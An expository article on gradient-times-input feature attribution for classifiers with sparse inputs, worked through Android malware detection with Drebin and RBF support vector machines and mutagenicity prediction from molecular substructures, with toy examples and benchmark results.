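# Gradient-times-input feature relevance for classifiers with sparse inputs

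## Classifiers, gradients and inputs that are mostly zero

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, molecules into mutagenic and harmless, or phone apps into malicious and benign. Most classifiers today learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule is usually far too large for anyone to read. Feature attribution methods try to explain individual decisions by giving each feature of an input a number for how much it mattered to the result. One of the oldest and least compute-intensive of these methods uses the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to its inputs. Gradient-times-input modifies this method slightly by multiplying each derivative by the value of the corresponding feature.

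Multiplying the gradient by the input matters most when nearly all the features of an input are zero. Suppose a detector flags an Android app as malware, and an analyst computes the gradient to find out why. When she sorts the features by the size of their derivatives, she finds several permissions near the top that the app never requests. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the usual outcome on such data: many of the features that the gradient marks as influential are not in the app, which makes the explanation hard to interpret. The derivatives are correct, but for an absent permission they measure how the detector's output would respond to a small change in that feature, not what the feature contributed to the decision.

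### Feature vectors, scores and thresholds

To classify an app, a classifier needs it as a feature vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one numerical entry for each property under consideration. In the malware detector Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), the properties are text strings that a scan finds in the app's files, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contacts. The strings fall into eight groups. An entry is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. An app that sends premium text messages will have a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and, most likely, a 0 for DELETE_PACKAGES.

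The classifier computes a single score, f(x), from x and labels the app as malware if the score is above a threshold and as benign if it is below. Gradient methods differentiate the score rather than the label, because the label changes only at the threshold, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

Drebin's score is linear. It has the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where training fixes a weight wᵢ for each feature and a constant b. With entries of 0 and 1, computing the score amounts to adding up the weights of the strings that the app contains. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends expensive text messages during installation, Arp and colleagues found the largest average contributions at the function call sendSMS (1.12) and the permission SEND_SMS (0.84). A nonlinear classifier does not hold each feature to one fixed weight. What SEND_SMS adds to the score may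 then depend on what else the app contains. Neural networks are nonlinear in this sense, and so are support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which score an input by its similarity to training examples.

### Where the zeros come from

Presence flags like Drebin's are one source of zeros. *A Comparative Analysis of Android Malware* (2019) uses only 230 flags per app, one for every permission that occurs in its collection. Drebin's vectors are much longer because nobody picked the strings in advance, and every string in the training apps gets its own entry. There are roughly 545,000 entries, of which an average app fills 48, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018). An input like this, with fewer than one entry in 11,000 non-zero, is sparse. A feature is present in an input if its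 value is non-zero and absent if its value is zero, provided that zero encodes "not there".

Newer apps give even longer vectors. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) retrained the detector on apps from 2017 to 2019 and got 1.2 to 1.5 million features. About nine in ten of these were component names and network addresses, which developers choose freely and which seldom recur. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) counted three million features in a more recent collection, of which 600,000 occurred in at least two apps.

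Counts are a second source of zeros. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, described each of 6,512 chemical compounds by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in it. A document represented by a count for every word in the dictionary has an even larger share of zeros. The third source is one-hot coding, which turns a feature with K possible unordered values into K entries, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Each letter of a DNA sequence therefore takes up four entries, three of which are zero.

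After preprocessing, a zero may no longer mean that a feature is absent. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled their substructure counts by the mean and variance of the training set, so a zero represents an average count, and a substructure that the molecule lacks has a negative value.

### The gradient and the first-order approximation

The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the score changes as feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. A permission flag can only be 0 or 1, but the derivative still exists because the formula for f accepts any real numbers. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that many machine learning models convert binary variables to real values during fitting. The derivative's usefulness for a flag depends on how well it predicts the change in score when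 the flag switches between 0 and 1.

The tool for that prediction is the first-order Taylor approximation. For a change h in the input,

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + h_d·∂f/∂x_d.

The right-hand side replaces the curved surface of the score with its tangent plane at x. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), no linear function fits better in an infinitesimal region around x. Koenen and Wright (2023) stress in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that this fit is not guaranteed further away. This matters for features that can only be 0 or 1, because they cannot change by less than 1.

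A toy detector shows what can happen. Let x₁ be the permission to send text messages and x₂ the permission to read contacts, let the threshold be 0, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 0.5.

An app that requests only the first permission is the point (1, 0). Its score is 0.5, so the detector flags it. The partial derivatives are 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁, which at this point gives the gradient (2, 3). For a small step of 0.1 in both features the approximation predicts a score of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the true value is 1.04. Whole steps turn out less well:

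| Change to the app | Estimated change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the text-message permission | −2 | −1 |
| Add the contacts permission | +3 | +3 |
| Do both | +1 | −1 |

The last row has the wrong sign because a sum of separate effects has no term for combinations. In this detector, the contacts permission matters only when the text-message permission is also present.

The error in the top row arises because the gradient depends partly on scores for inputs that no app could produce. Replacing x₁² with x₁ in the formula leaves the score unchanged for all four possible apps, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but the first derivative at (1, 0) drops from 2 to 1 and the estimate becomes exact. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Oops I Took A Gradient* that many continuous functions can agree on the same discrete points, and their analysis favours the one whose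 gradient varies least. Someone building a model may be able to choose that function, but an analyst explaining a trained detector has to use the existing formula.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Koenen and Wright distinguish the two using a linear model, where the weights wᵢ are global because they describe how each feature affects the score in general, and the products wᵢxᵢ are local because they split up the score of one input.

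The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, which is the same for every input, as Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) note in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*. This makes it a global explanation. An analyst who mistook it for a local one on Drebin would get the same list of half a million weights for a pocket calculator and a text-message trojan, although only a few dozen of those weights apply to either app.

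With a nonlinear score, the gradient changes from point to point, so it carries local information. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise points inside a right-angled triangle. In a global analysis, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important. The gradient shows that both coordinates matter along the hypotenuse and at the corners, but along each of the other two sides the decision depends almost entirely on one.

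Terminology varies across the literature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the raw gradient a "local" attribution and gradient-times-input a "global" one, though they use both terms for attributions that concern a single input.

### Removing a feature and adding one

A 0/1 feature can change in only one way, depending on its current value. If the feature is present, it can only go from 1 to 0, so h = −1 and the estimated change in the score from removing it is −∂f/∂xᵢ. If it is absent, it can only go from 0 to 1, so h = +1 and the estimated change from adding it to the app is +∂f/∂xᵢ.

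Grathwohl and colleagues combine both cases in one expression, −(2xᵢ − 1)·∂f/∂xᵢ, where the leading factor is −1 for a present feature and +1 for an absent one. They wanted to sample from probability distributions over bit strings and needed to know which bits were worth flipping. Trying every flip takes one evaluation of f per bit, while a single gradient gives estimates for all of them. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) applies the same shortcut to neural network weights restricted to −1 and +1. In a one-hot code, every valid change switches one flag on and another off, so the estimate becomes a difference between two derivatives.

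Ranking features by the raw gradient assumes that a coordinate with a larger absolute derivative is more relevant to the prediction, as *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) states explicitly. On a sparse input, such a ranking mixes estimates of the effect of removing present features with estimates of the effect of adding absent ones. In the toy example, the contacts permission, with a derivative of 3, ranks above the text-message permission, with 2. But the app does not have the contacts permission, while removing the text-message permission would lower the score to −0.5, so the app would be classified as benign. For an average Drebin app, the list would hold 48 removal estimates and more than 545,000 addition estimates. Unless the large derivatives are heavily concentrated on the strings present in the app, absent features will fill most of the top places.

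Gradients and gradient-times-input are useful for different questions, as a financial example from Ancona and colleagues shows. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow over ten years into a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so any additional money should go into the second investment. But if the original stakes were $100,000 and $1,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. If the second stake had been zero, it would have contributed nothing, though its derivative would still be 10. Similarly, a malware author choosing harmless-looking strings to add to an app needs the gradient, while an analyst explaining the app's current score needs gradient-times-input.

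Gradient-times-input estimates how far the score would fall if a feature were removed. It is the elementwise product v = ∇f(x) ⊙ x, with entries vᵢ = xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. An absent feature gets exactly zero, however large its derivative. A present binary feature has the value 1, so its entry equals its derivative. A substructure that occurs three times gets three times its derivative, because removing it changes the input by −3. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the product as a first-order Taylor attribution whose reference input, the input against which it measures contributions, is all zeros. Melis and colleagues (2018) divide v by its l1 norm, ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to obtain the relevance vector r = v/‖v‖₁. If v = (2, −1, 0, 1), the norm is 4 and the relevances are 50, −25, 0 and 25 percent, where the minus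 sign marks a feature that lowers the score. The division preserves the ranking and lets an analyst compare shares across apps. It also discards the size of v, so two apps can have the same relevance vector even if the estimated effects in one are a hundred times those in the other.

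## Toxic molecules: the gradient alone as an explanation

Baehrens and colleagues explained decisions with the gradient, without multiplying it by the input. Their largest experiment concerned mutagenic molecules, which can cause mutations in DNA, and its explanations include features that the molecule being explained lacks.

Drug developers check for mutagenicity with the Ames test. It uses strains of Salmonella that cannot make histidine, an amino acid they need to grow. On a medium without histidine, colonies appear only after a mutation repairs this defect, so a compound that produces many extra colonies probably damages DNA. A positive result can halt work on a whole chemical family (McCarren, Springer and Whitehead, 2011, *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*). Chemists therefore want to predict the result from a molecule's structure and to know which part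 is responsible. This knowledge can guide changes to the molecule, and it helps experts who have to review a prediction for a regulator (Walter, Webb and Gillet, 2024, *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*).

### The gradient of a class probability

With two classes, the score is the probability p(x) that the classifier assigns to the positive class, here "mutagenic". Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a decision as the gradient of this score at the molecule in question, ∇p(x). A small increase in a feature would raise the predicted probability of mutagenicity if the feature's entry in the gradient is positive, and lower it if the entry is negative. The gradient points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, so a chemist who wants to make a molecule safer would look at −∇p(x).

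For more than two classes, the explanation is the gradient of the probability that the molecule does not belong to its assigned class. A positive entry then means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely. This definition agrees with the two-class one for a molecule labelled harmless but has the opposite sign for one labelled mutagenic, which can easily cause mistakes when comparing results. The mutagenicity experiment uses the two-class version.

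The classifier in that experiment was a Gaussian process, which judges a new molecule by its similarity to the training molecules. It first computes a weighted sum

m(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

where k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²) is close to 1 if x and training molecule i are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Training sets the weights αᵢ. A second step converts m(x), together with an estimate of its uncertainty, into a probability. Leaving the uncertainty aside, the derivatives of p are proportional to those of m, which are

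∂m/∂xⱼ = 2w · Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ).

Because of the last factor, an absent substructure can have a large derivative. Suppose a molecule x has no epoxide, a reactive ring of one oxygen and two carbons. The factor is zero for every training molecule that also has none, so the derivative depends only on training molecules that have an epoxide. It is positive if the ones most similar to x mostly have positive weights, as mutagens typically do. If x has one epoxide, training molecules with exactly one contribute nothing, and the derivative depends on similar molecules with none or several.

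The conversion to a probability also multiplies all derivatives by a common factor, which shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain. At a probability of 97.7 percent, the factor is about a seventh of its value at 50 percent. It does not change the ranking of features within one molecule, and dividing by the l1 norm would cancel it. Without this normalization, molecules with uncertain predictions count for more in an average over many molecules.

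### Ranking the known toxicophores

The data set contains Ames results for 6,512 compounds, of which McCarren and colleagues count 3,503 as positive and 3,009 as negative. A compound is positive if it significantly increases colony growth in at least one bacterial strain, according to TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 1*. These labels contain errors. When Novartis tested 237 of its own compounds more than once, 49 gave conflicting results.

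Baehrens and colleagues trained the Gaussian process on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve was 84 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen mutagen had a higher predicted probability of being mutagenic than a randomly chosen non-mutagen 84 percent of the time. They then computed the gradient for every test compound and repeated the procedure on ten other random splits, with similar results.

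To judge the gradients, their values were compared with what toxicologists already knew. Kazius defines a toxicophore as a chemical substructure related to a toxic effect (*Computers and drug discovery*, 2008). The 142 substructures used as features included ten toxicophores from an earlier list by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, and five "detoxicophores", which make certain toxicophores harmless. The classifier received no information about which features these were.

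Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by their average gradient over the test compounds. Nine of the ten toxicophores ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, compared with about 71.5 for a random order. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contain it, and too few of those were in the training set for the classifier to learn its effect. The gradient therefore fairly described a classifier that modeled the chemistry incorrectly.

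The agreement with toxicology is somewhat less independent than it looks. TU Berlin credits 2,527 of the compounds to the paper in which Kazius and his co-authors derived their toxicophores. A classifier trained partly on those compounds should find many of the same patterns, so the ranking is weaker evidence of chemical discovery. It still shows that the gradient can recover patterns from a classifier too complex to read directly.

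Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but Baehrens and colleagues found an exception among steroids, which are molecules built around four fused carbon rings. Almost all epoxide-containing steroids had gradients just below zero for the epoxide count, while almost all other compounds with epoxides had positive gradients. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, so the local explanations were right where a global ranking would have been misleading. Aliphatic nitrosamine showed a similar but less clear pattern, which the researchers had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

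### Most test molecules lack the toxicophore

Any given toxicophore is missing from most molecules. Aromatic amines are among the more familiar toxicophores, and McCarren and colleagues found only 461 of them in two literature collections, the larger of which has 6,512 compounds. They had excluded amines with other mutagenic substructures, so the full number is higher. An average gradient over 4,512 test compounds therefore consists mostly of addition estimates.

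Baehrens and colleagues interpret their results this way too, saying that adding toxicophores to the test compounds would raise the predicted probability of mutagenicity and adding detoxicophores would lower it. They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists start from a promising compound and try modifications. Absent features belong in the list for this purpose, because a chemist deciding which group to attach next needs to know that an azide would be risky, even if the current molecule has none.

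But the same list poorly explains why the classifier called the current molecule mutagenic. The missing azide may rank first even though it contributed nothing, like the contacts permission in the toy malware detector. Multiplying each derivative by its substructure's count would remove the azide from the list, but only with the original counts, since the rescaled counts are not zero for absent substructures.

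The steroid finding works better as an explanation of individual decisions. As Baehrens and colleagues describe it, the comparison concerns compounds that contain an epoxide, so the gradients estimate the effect of removing it. A gradient near zero suggests that the epoxide in a steroid hardly affects the steroid's predicted mutagenicity.

The derivative for a rare substructure needs care even when it is used to choose modifications. If one compound in a hundred contains the substructure, the standard deviation of its count is about 0.1. Once the count is divided by its standard deviation, adding a single copy changes the input by about 10 units, and the derivative may predict the effect of so large a change badly.

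### Zero gradients and points far from the data

Baehrens and colleagues discuss several situations in which the gradient fails, including at a point where the class probability is at its maximum. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a row, with the middle cluster in one class and the two outer clusters in the other. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the classification, but the probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so all partial derivatives are zero there. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, still identifies the horizontal direction as the important one. It cannot indicate whether to go left or right, and here both directions lead to the other class.

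If the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero and this remedy fails. A classifier that is completely certain about a large group of molecules therefore gives no local explanation for any of them.

A different problem arises far from the training data, where a Gaussian process returns to a probability of 0.5 because there are no nearby examples to inform the prediction. At the outer edge of a region of harmless molecules, the predicted probability of mutagenicity therefore rises towards 0.5 in the direction of empty space, and the gradient points that way, away from the known mutagens. Baehrens and colleagues consider this mostly unimportant because such gradients are tiny. When they drew all gradients at the same length, however, the misleading arrows looked as important as the rest. Dividing by the l1 norm would also hide how small these gradients are,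 so an analyst who reports relevance shares should keep the size of the original vector as well.

Gradients are also more sensitive than predictions to outliers in the training data. A single mislabelled compound can change the predicted probability only slightly but change its gradient a lot. Baehrens and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by averaging the gradients over a small box around the point of interest.

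### Imitating a classifier that has no probabilities

Many classifiers do not produce a class probability. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k most similar training examples, so its output jumps between labels and has no usable slope. A support vector machine has a smooth score, but the score levels off far from the training data, and its derivative can point in the wrong direction.

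For these cases, Baehrens and colleagues train a differentiable surrogate model that imitates the original classifier. They label the training points with the original classifier's decisions and place a Gaussian bump of width σ on each point. The surrogate then uses a Parzen window estimate, in which the probability of a class at x is the total height of that class's bumps at x divided by the total height of all bumps at x. They choose σ so that the surrogate disagrees with the original classifier as rarely as possible, and then differentiate the surrogate.

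They tried this on the 150 flowers of the Iris data set, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 4 to separate Iris versicolor from two other species. The best surrogate, with σ = 0.26, had an error of 3 percent. Its gradients depended mainly on petal length and width, but in opposite directions for the two other species, because setosa's petals are smaller than versicolor's, while virginica's are larger. They also applied the method to a support vector machine for handwritten digits.

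Choosing the width σ involves a compromise. In another example, the σ that best matched the original classifier left the gradient at zero everywhere except near the class boundaries. A larger σ also gave useful gradients inside the classes but reduced accuracy somewhat, and a still larger one made some gradients point the wrong way. Because the surrogate uses only the labels a classifier assigns, two classifiers that assign the same labels get identical explanations, even if they calculate those labels in entirely different ways.

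### Tests on molecules with a known rule

Comparing explanations with toxicology tests the classifier and the explanation method together. If a known toxicophore ranks low, either could be at fault, as with the aromatic nitrosamine. More recent benchmarks use tasks with simple rules, so the correct explanation is known. Their classifiers are graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds directly as input and pass information between neighbouring atoms.

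Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained such networks on 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting a boron atom or counting rings. For molecules that contained the pattern, they measured how well each method ranked its atoms above the others, again with the area under the curve. The raw gradient, which they call "saliency", scored 0.85 and gradient-times-input 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. For molecules without the pattern, they counted how often each method correctly singled out no atom. The raw gradient did so in 51 percent of cases and gradient-times-input in 54 percent.

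Multiplying the gradient by the input makes little difference because every atom of a molecule is present. If the network predicts "no boron", the reason is that something is missing, which neither method can mark on the molecule. Some atoms still stand out because the network's output responds more strongly to them.

However, a trained network may not follow the intended rule. When Proszewska and colleagues replaced the relevant atoms with carbon, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell from 99.8 to 0 percent on the boron task. On a task based on 480 more complex patterns, it fell only from 94 to 40 percent, so that network was probably also using other clues.

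Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif by a known rule, so the researchers know exactly which atoms it uses. They checked every network on more than five million molecules without the motif and on molecules with it, and found no errors. For each network, they then tested the explanations on up to 10,000 molecules with the motif and 10,000 without it.

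Each network has two versions that differ in the final step. In one, the score is the strongest response at any atom and has no upper limit, while in the other it is capped at 1. Both versions classify every tested molecule correctly, but their gradients differ completely. The table gives the mean area under the curve for molecules that contain the motif, and its last column covers a separate network described below.

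| Method | Uncapped score | Capped score | Fluorine-carbonyl network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |

With the capped score, a molecule that contains the motif has the maximum score of 1, where the computed derivatives are all zero. Baehrens and colleagues warned about this kind of flat region. Removing an atom from a molecule's only copy of the motif would lower the score from 1 to 0, yet the gradient is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, here all zeros, to the actual molecule, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. This works because the path passes through the region where the score rises.

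In the uncapped version, the gradient also fails if a molecule contains the motif twice. Only the stronger response determines the score, so the gradient marks only one copy. Matuszek and colleagues caution against using these numbers to rank methods in general, since hand-built networks cannot show how often such failures occur in trained ones.

The separate network uses a more standard design and detects both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). Each atom enters as a one-hot code for its element. Internally, the network represents oxygen by a row of zeros and every other element by a row containing a large negative number. The derivative for the oxygen entry is therefore zero, so gradient-times-input misses the oxygen in the carbonyl group.

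The raw gradient does mark this oxygen, but only through the entries for other elements. Matuszek and colleagues call this accidental, but it has some justification, because replacing the oxygen with a carbon would switch the oxygen entry off and the carbon entry on, and to first order the entire effect comes from the carbon entry. Gradient-times-input gives that entry zero relevance because the atom is not carbon.

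## Android malware: why gradients name absent features, and the product with the input

An analyst checking a flagged app needs to know only which features present in the app raised its score, unlike a chemist choosing the next modification to a molecule. Drebin could already list these features in 2014 because its score is linear. In 2018, Melis and colleagues used gradient-times-input to do the same for nonlinear detectors.

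### What Drebin reads from an app

An Android app is a zipped archive with two files that matter here. The manifest declares the app's parts and the permissions it requests, and a second file holds the compiled code. Drebin scans both without running the app. Arp and colleagues give examples for each of its eight feature sets:

| Source | Feature set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | android.hardware.telephony |
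| Manifest | Requested permissions | SEND_SMS |
| Manifest | App components | names of background services |
| Manifest | Filtered intents (events the app reacts to) | BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Code | Restricted API calls (calls that need a permission) | sendTextMessage |
| Code | Used permissions | SEND_SMS |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | getSubscriberId |
| Code | Network addresses | lebar.gicp.net |

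Each string has a prefix that identifies its set, so a string found in two sets fills two entries of the feature vector. An app that sends text messages can have strings in at least five of the eight sets.

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine. Training chooses the weights that give the boundary between malicious and benign apps the widest possible margin. Arp and colleagues used 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012, counting an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners detected it. On apps held back from training, Drebin detected 94 percent of the malware and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the benign apps.

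This way of describing apps is still in use. When Daoudi and colleagues retrained Drebin on apps from 2019, it had an F1 score of 0.979 on test apps from the same year. According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), linear, tree-based and neural malware detectors all work with the same 0/1 vector of Drebin features. The vectors also remain sparse. Malicious apps in the *AndroTruth* (2025) collection have a mean of 99.1 Drebin-style features and a median of 79.

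### Drebin's own explanations

As Drebin adds up the weights of an app's strings, it keeps the k largest weights that push the app towards the malicious side and inserts the corresponding strings into prepared sentences such as "Communication with host …". Arp and colleagues give the example of GoldDream, a trojan that monitors a phone and sends the data to a server. Their sample requests 16 permissions at installation, which many users would ignore. Drebin's explanation instead lists contact with an external server and the sending of text messages.

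Melis and colleagues describe these explanations slightly differently, as the present features with the highest absolute weights, which would include features that count in the app's favour. Drebin's original list contains only incriminating features, which limits its use for checking false alarms. Arp and colleagues found that most wrongly flagged apps use text messages and access sensitive data, and that they often show very little benign behaviour. The list can reveal the suspicious behaviour that leads to a false alarm, but not the lack of benign behaviour.

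Daoudi and colleagues raise another problem. In one malicious app, the intent SIG_STR had a weight of 0.966, but it is impossible to tell from this number alone whether SIG_STR dominated the decision or was one of many features that contributed similarly. The malicious apps in their test set had from four to more than a hundred incriminating features. Five strings, the number Arp and colleagues used in their experiments, could therefore be the whole explanation or a small part of it. Dividing by the l1 norm addresses this problem.

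### Why the raw gradient names absent features

A linear detector's gradient is the same weight vector w for every app, so sorting it by absolute value puts the model's most extreme weights first. The three largest contributions in Arp and colleagues' family averages are SIG_STR (2.02), system/bin/su (1.30) and BATTERY_CHANGED_ACTION (1.26), all from DroidKungFu, a family that tries to gain full control of the phone. None of these is among the top five for FakeInstaller, whose largest contribution is smaller than all three. The raw gradient for a FakeInstaller app would therefore probably begin with strings typical of a different family.

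A nonlinear detector could in principle avoid this, since its gradient depends on the app. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel shows why it usually does not. Its score is

f(x) = b + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, sᵢ), with K(x, sᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − sᵢ‖²).

The sᵢ are support vectors, the training apps that the machine keeps for comparison. The coefficient cᵢ is positive if the app is malicious and negative if it is benign. With 0/1 features, the squared distance ‖x − sᵢ‖² counts the features that one app has and the other lacks, as Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) point out in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*. Each difference multiplies the similarity K by e^(−γ).

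Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2020), in *A Weighted Solution to SVM Actionability and Interpretability*, use the derivative of this kernel to find the easiest way for a patient to move from a high-risk to a low-risk prediction. Applied to the score, their formula gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, sᵢ)(sᵢⱼ − xⱼ).

The Gaussian process for molecules had a derivative of the same form. For 0/1 features, the last factor can only be −1, 0 or 1, which leads to two simple rules:

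- If feature j is absent from x, the factor is 1 for support vectors that have the feature and 0 for the others. The derivative is 2γ times the sum of cᵢK(x, sᵢ) over the support vectors that **have** it.
- If feature j is present in x, the factor is 0 for support vectors that have the feature and −1 for the others. The derivative is −2γ times the sum of cᵢK(x, sᵢ) over the support vectors that **lack** it.

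An absent string therefore gets a large positive derivative if the malicious apps most similar to x contain it. Such close relatives are common because many members of a malware family are repackaged apps with slight modifications. Any string missing from x can rank near the top if several close relatives contain it.

### A toy app with six features

Suppose an app requests SEND_SMS and INTERNET but not RECEIVE_SMS, READ_CONTACTS, CAMERA or VIBRATE. Let γ = ln 2, so that every difference halves the similarity, let b = 0, and let the detector have four support vectors with coefficients of +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps:

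| Support vector | Its features | Differences from the app | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware A | SEND_SMS, INTERNET, RECEIVE_SMS | 1 | +0.5 |
| Malware B | INTERNET, READ_CONTACTS, RECEIVE_SMS | 3 | +0.125 |
| Benign C | INTERNET, CAMERA | 2 | −0.25 |
| Benign D | CAMERA, VIBRATE | 4 | −0.0625 |

The contributions add up to 0.3125. With a threshold of 0, the detector flags the app.

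RECEIVE_SMS is absent, and A and B have it, so its derivative is 2 ln 2 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.87. SEND_SMS is present, and B, C and D lack it, so its derivative is −2 ln 2 × (0.125 − 0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.26. The next table lists all six features by absolute derivative. Its last column gives each feature's true effect, which is the score with the feature minus the score without it.

| Feature | In the app? | Derivative | Gradient-times-input | Relevance | True effect |
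|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECEIVE_SMS | no | 0.87 | 0 | 0% | 0.78 |
| CAMERA | no | −0.43 | 0 | 0% | −0.63 |
| SEND_SMS | yes | 0.26 | 0.26 | 75% | 0.44 |
| READ_CONTACTS | no | 0.17 | 0 | 0% | 0.03 |
| INTERNET | yes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 25% | 0.25 |
| VIBRATE | no | −0.09 | 0 | 0% | −0.25 |

The two features with the largest derivatives are both absent from the app, like the contacts permission in the earlier toy detector. SEND_SMS ranks third, but without it the score would be −0.125 and the detector would classify the app as benign.

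The derivatives also underestimate the true effects of both present features, which happens systematically with an RBF kernel. Removing a feature makes the app more similar to support vectors that lack it and less similar to those that have it. The derivative reflects only the first effect, because the squared difference between two values has zero slope where they are equal. Let A be the sum of cᵢK(x, sᵢ) over the support vectors that have the feature and B the sum over those that lack it. For small γ, the true effect is about γ(A − B), but the derivative is −2γB for a present feature and 2γA for an absent one. Since A + B = f(x) − b, the derivative is too low by about γ(f(x) − b) for every present feature and too high by the same amount for every absent one.

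If f(x) is greater than b, the raw gradient overstates how strongly absent strings would indicate malware and understates how strongly present ones do. Multiplying by the input removes the absent strings but does not correct the understatement for the present ones, so a present string that weakly indicates malware can even get a negative relevance.

The cause is the same as in the earlier example with x₁² and x₁, where two formulas agreed on every possible app but had different gradients. For values of 0 and 1, (xⱼ − sⱼ)² equals xⱼ + sⱼ − 2xⱼsⱼ. Using the second expression in the kernel leaves every app's score unchanged, but the derivative becomes γ(A − B) for both present and absent features. In the toy example, this gives 0.48 for SEND_SMS and 0.30 for INTERNET, much closer to the true values of 0.44 and 0.25.

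### The product with the input

Melis and colleagues rank an app's features by the absolute values of the relevance vector r = v/‖v‖₁, where v is gradient-times-input. They object to two earlier methods, the gradient of Baehrens and colleagues and LIME. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input, so whether it shares the gradient's fault depends on how it alters the copies.

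The idea for v comes from the directional derivative, the rate at which a function changes along a given direction u. It equals the sum of uⱼ·∂f/∂xⱼ over all features. If the direction is x, this sum is v₁ + … + v_d, the rate at which the score changes as all present features grow in proportion. Each component of v is one feature's contribution to that rate.

Melis and colleagues also describe the step as projecting the gradient onto x, which is misleading if taken literally. The geometric projection of the gradient onto x is a multiple of x, so with 0/1 features it would give every present feature the same value and could not rank them.

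"Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection" says that the normalization ensures that only features with non-zero values count as relevant, but multiplying the gradient by the input already does this. When features are 0 or 1, the multiplication simply removes the gradient entries for absent features. In a linear detector, the remaining entries are the weights of the strings in the app. Ranking them gives the same kind of explanation as Drebin, but also includes features that count in the app's favour. The new method therefore adds nothing to the ranking in the linear case. It is meant to extend such rankings to nonlinear detectors, whose features have no fixed weights.

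### What the l1 norm changes

The division leaves the ranking within one app unchanged but affects comparisons between apps, as the results of Melis and colleagues show. They trained several detectors on Drebin's data and explained the decisions on three apps: a benign app, a malicious app from the SmsWatcher family and one from the Plankton family. Three features appear in the linear detector's top ten for both of the first two apps:

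| Feature | Benign app | SmsWatcher app | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS (requested permission) | 26.89% | 10.94% | 2.46 |
| LAUNCHER (filtered intent) | −15.40% | −6.26% | 2.46 |
| SEND_SMS (used permission) | 9.42% | 3.83% | 2.46 |

Requesting SEND_SMS adds the same amount to both apps' scores, because the detector is linear and the permission has the same weight in each. Its percentage is lower for the SmsWatcher app only because the absolute weights in that app add up to 2.46 times as much as in the other.

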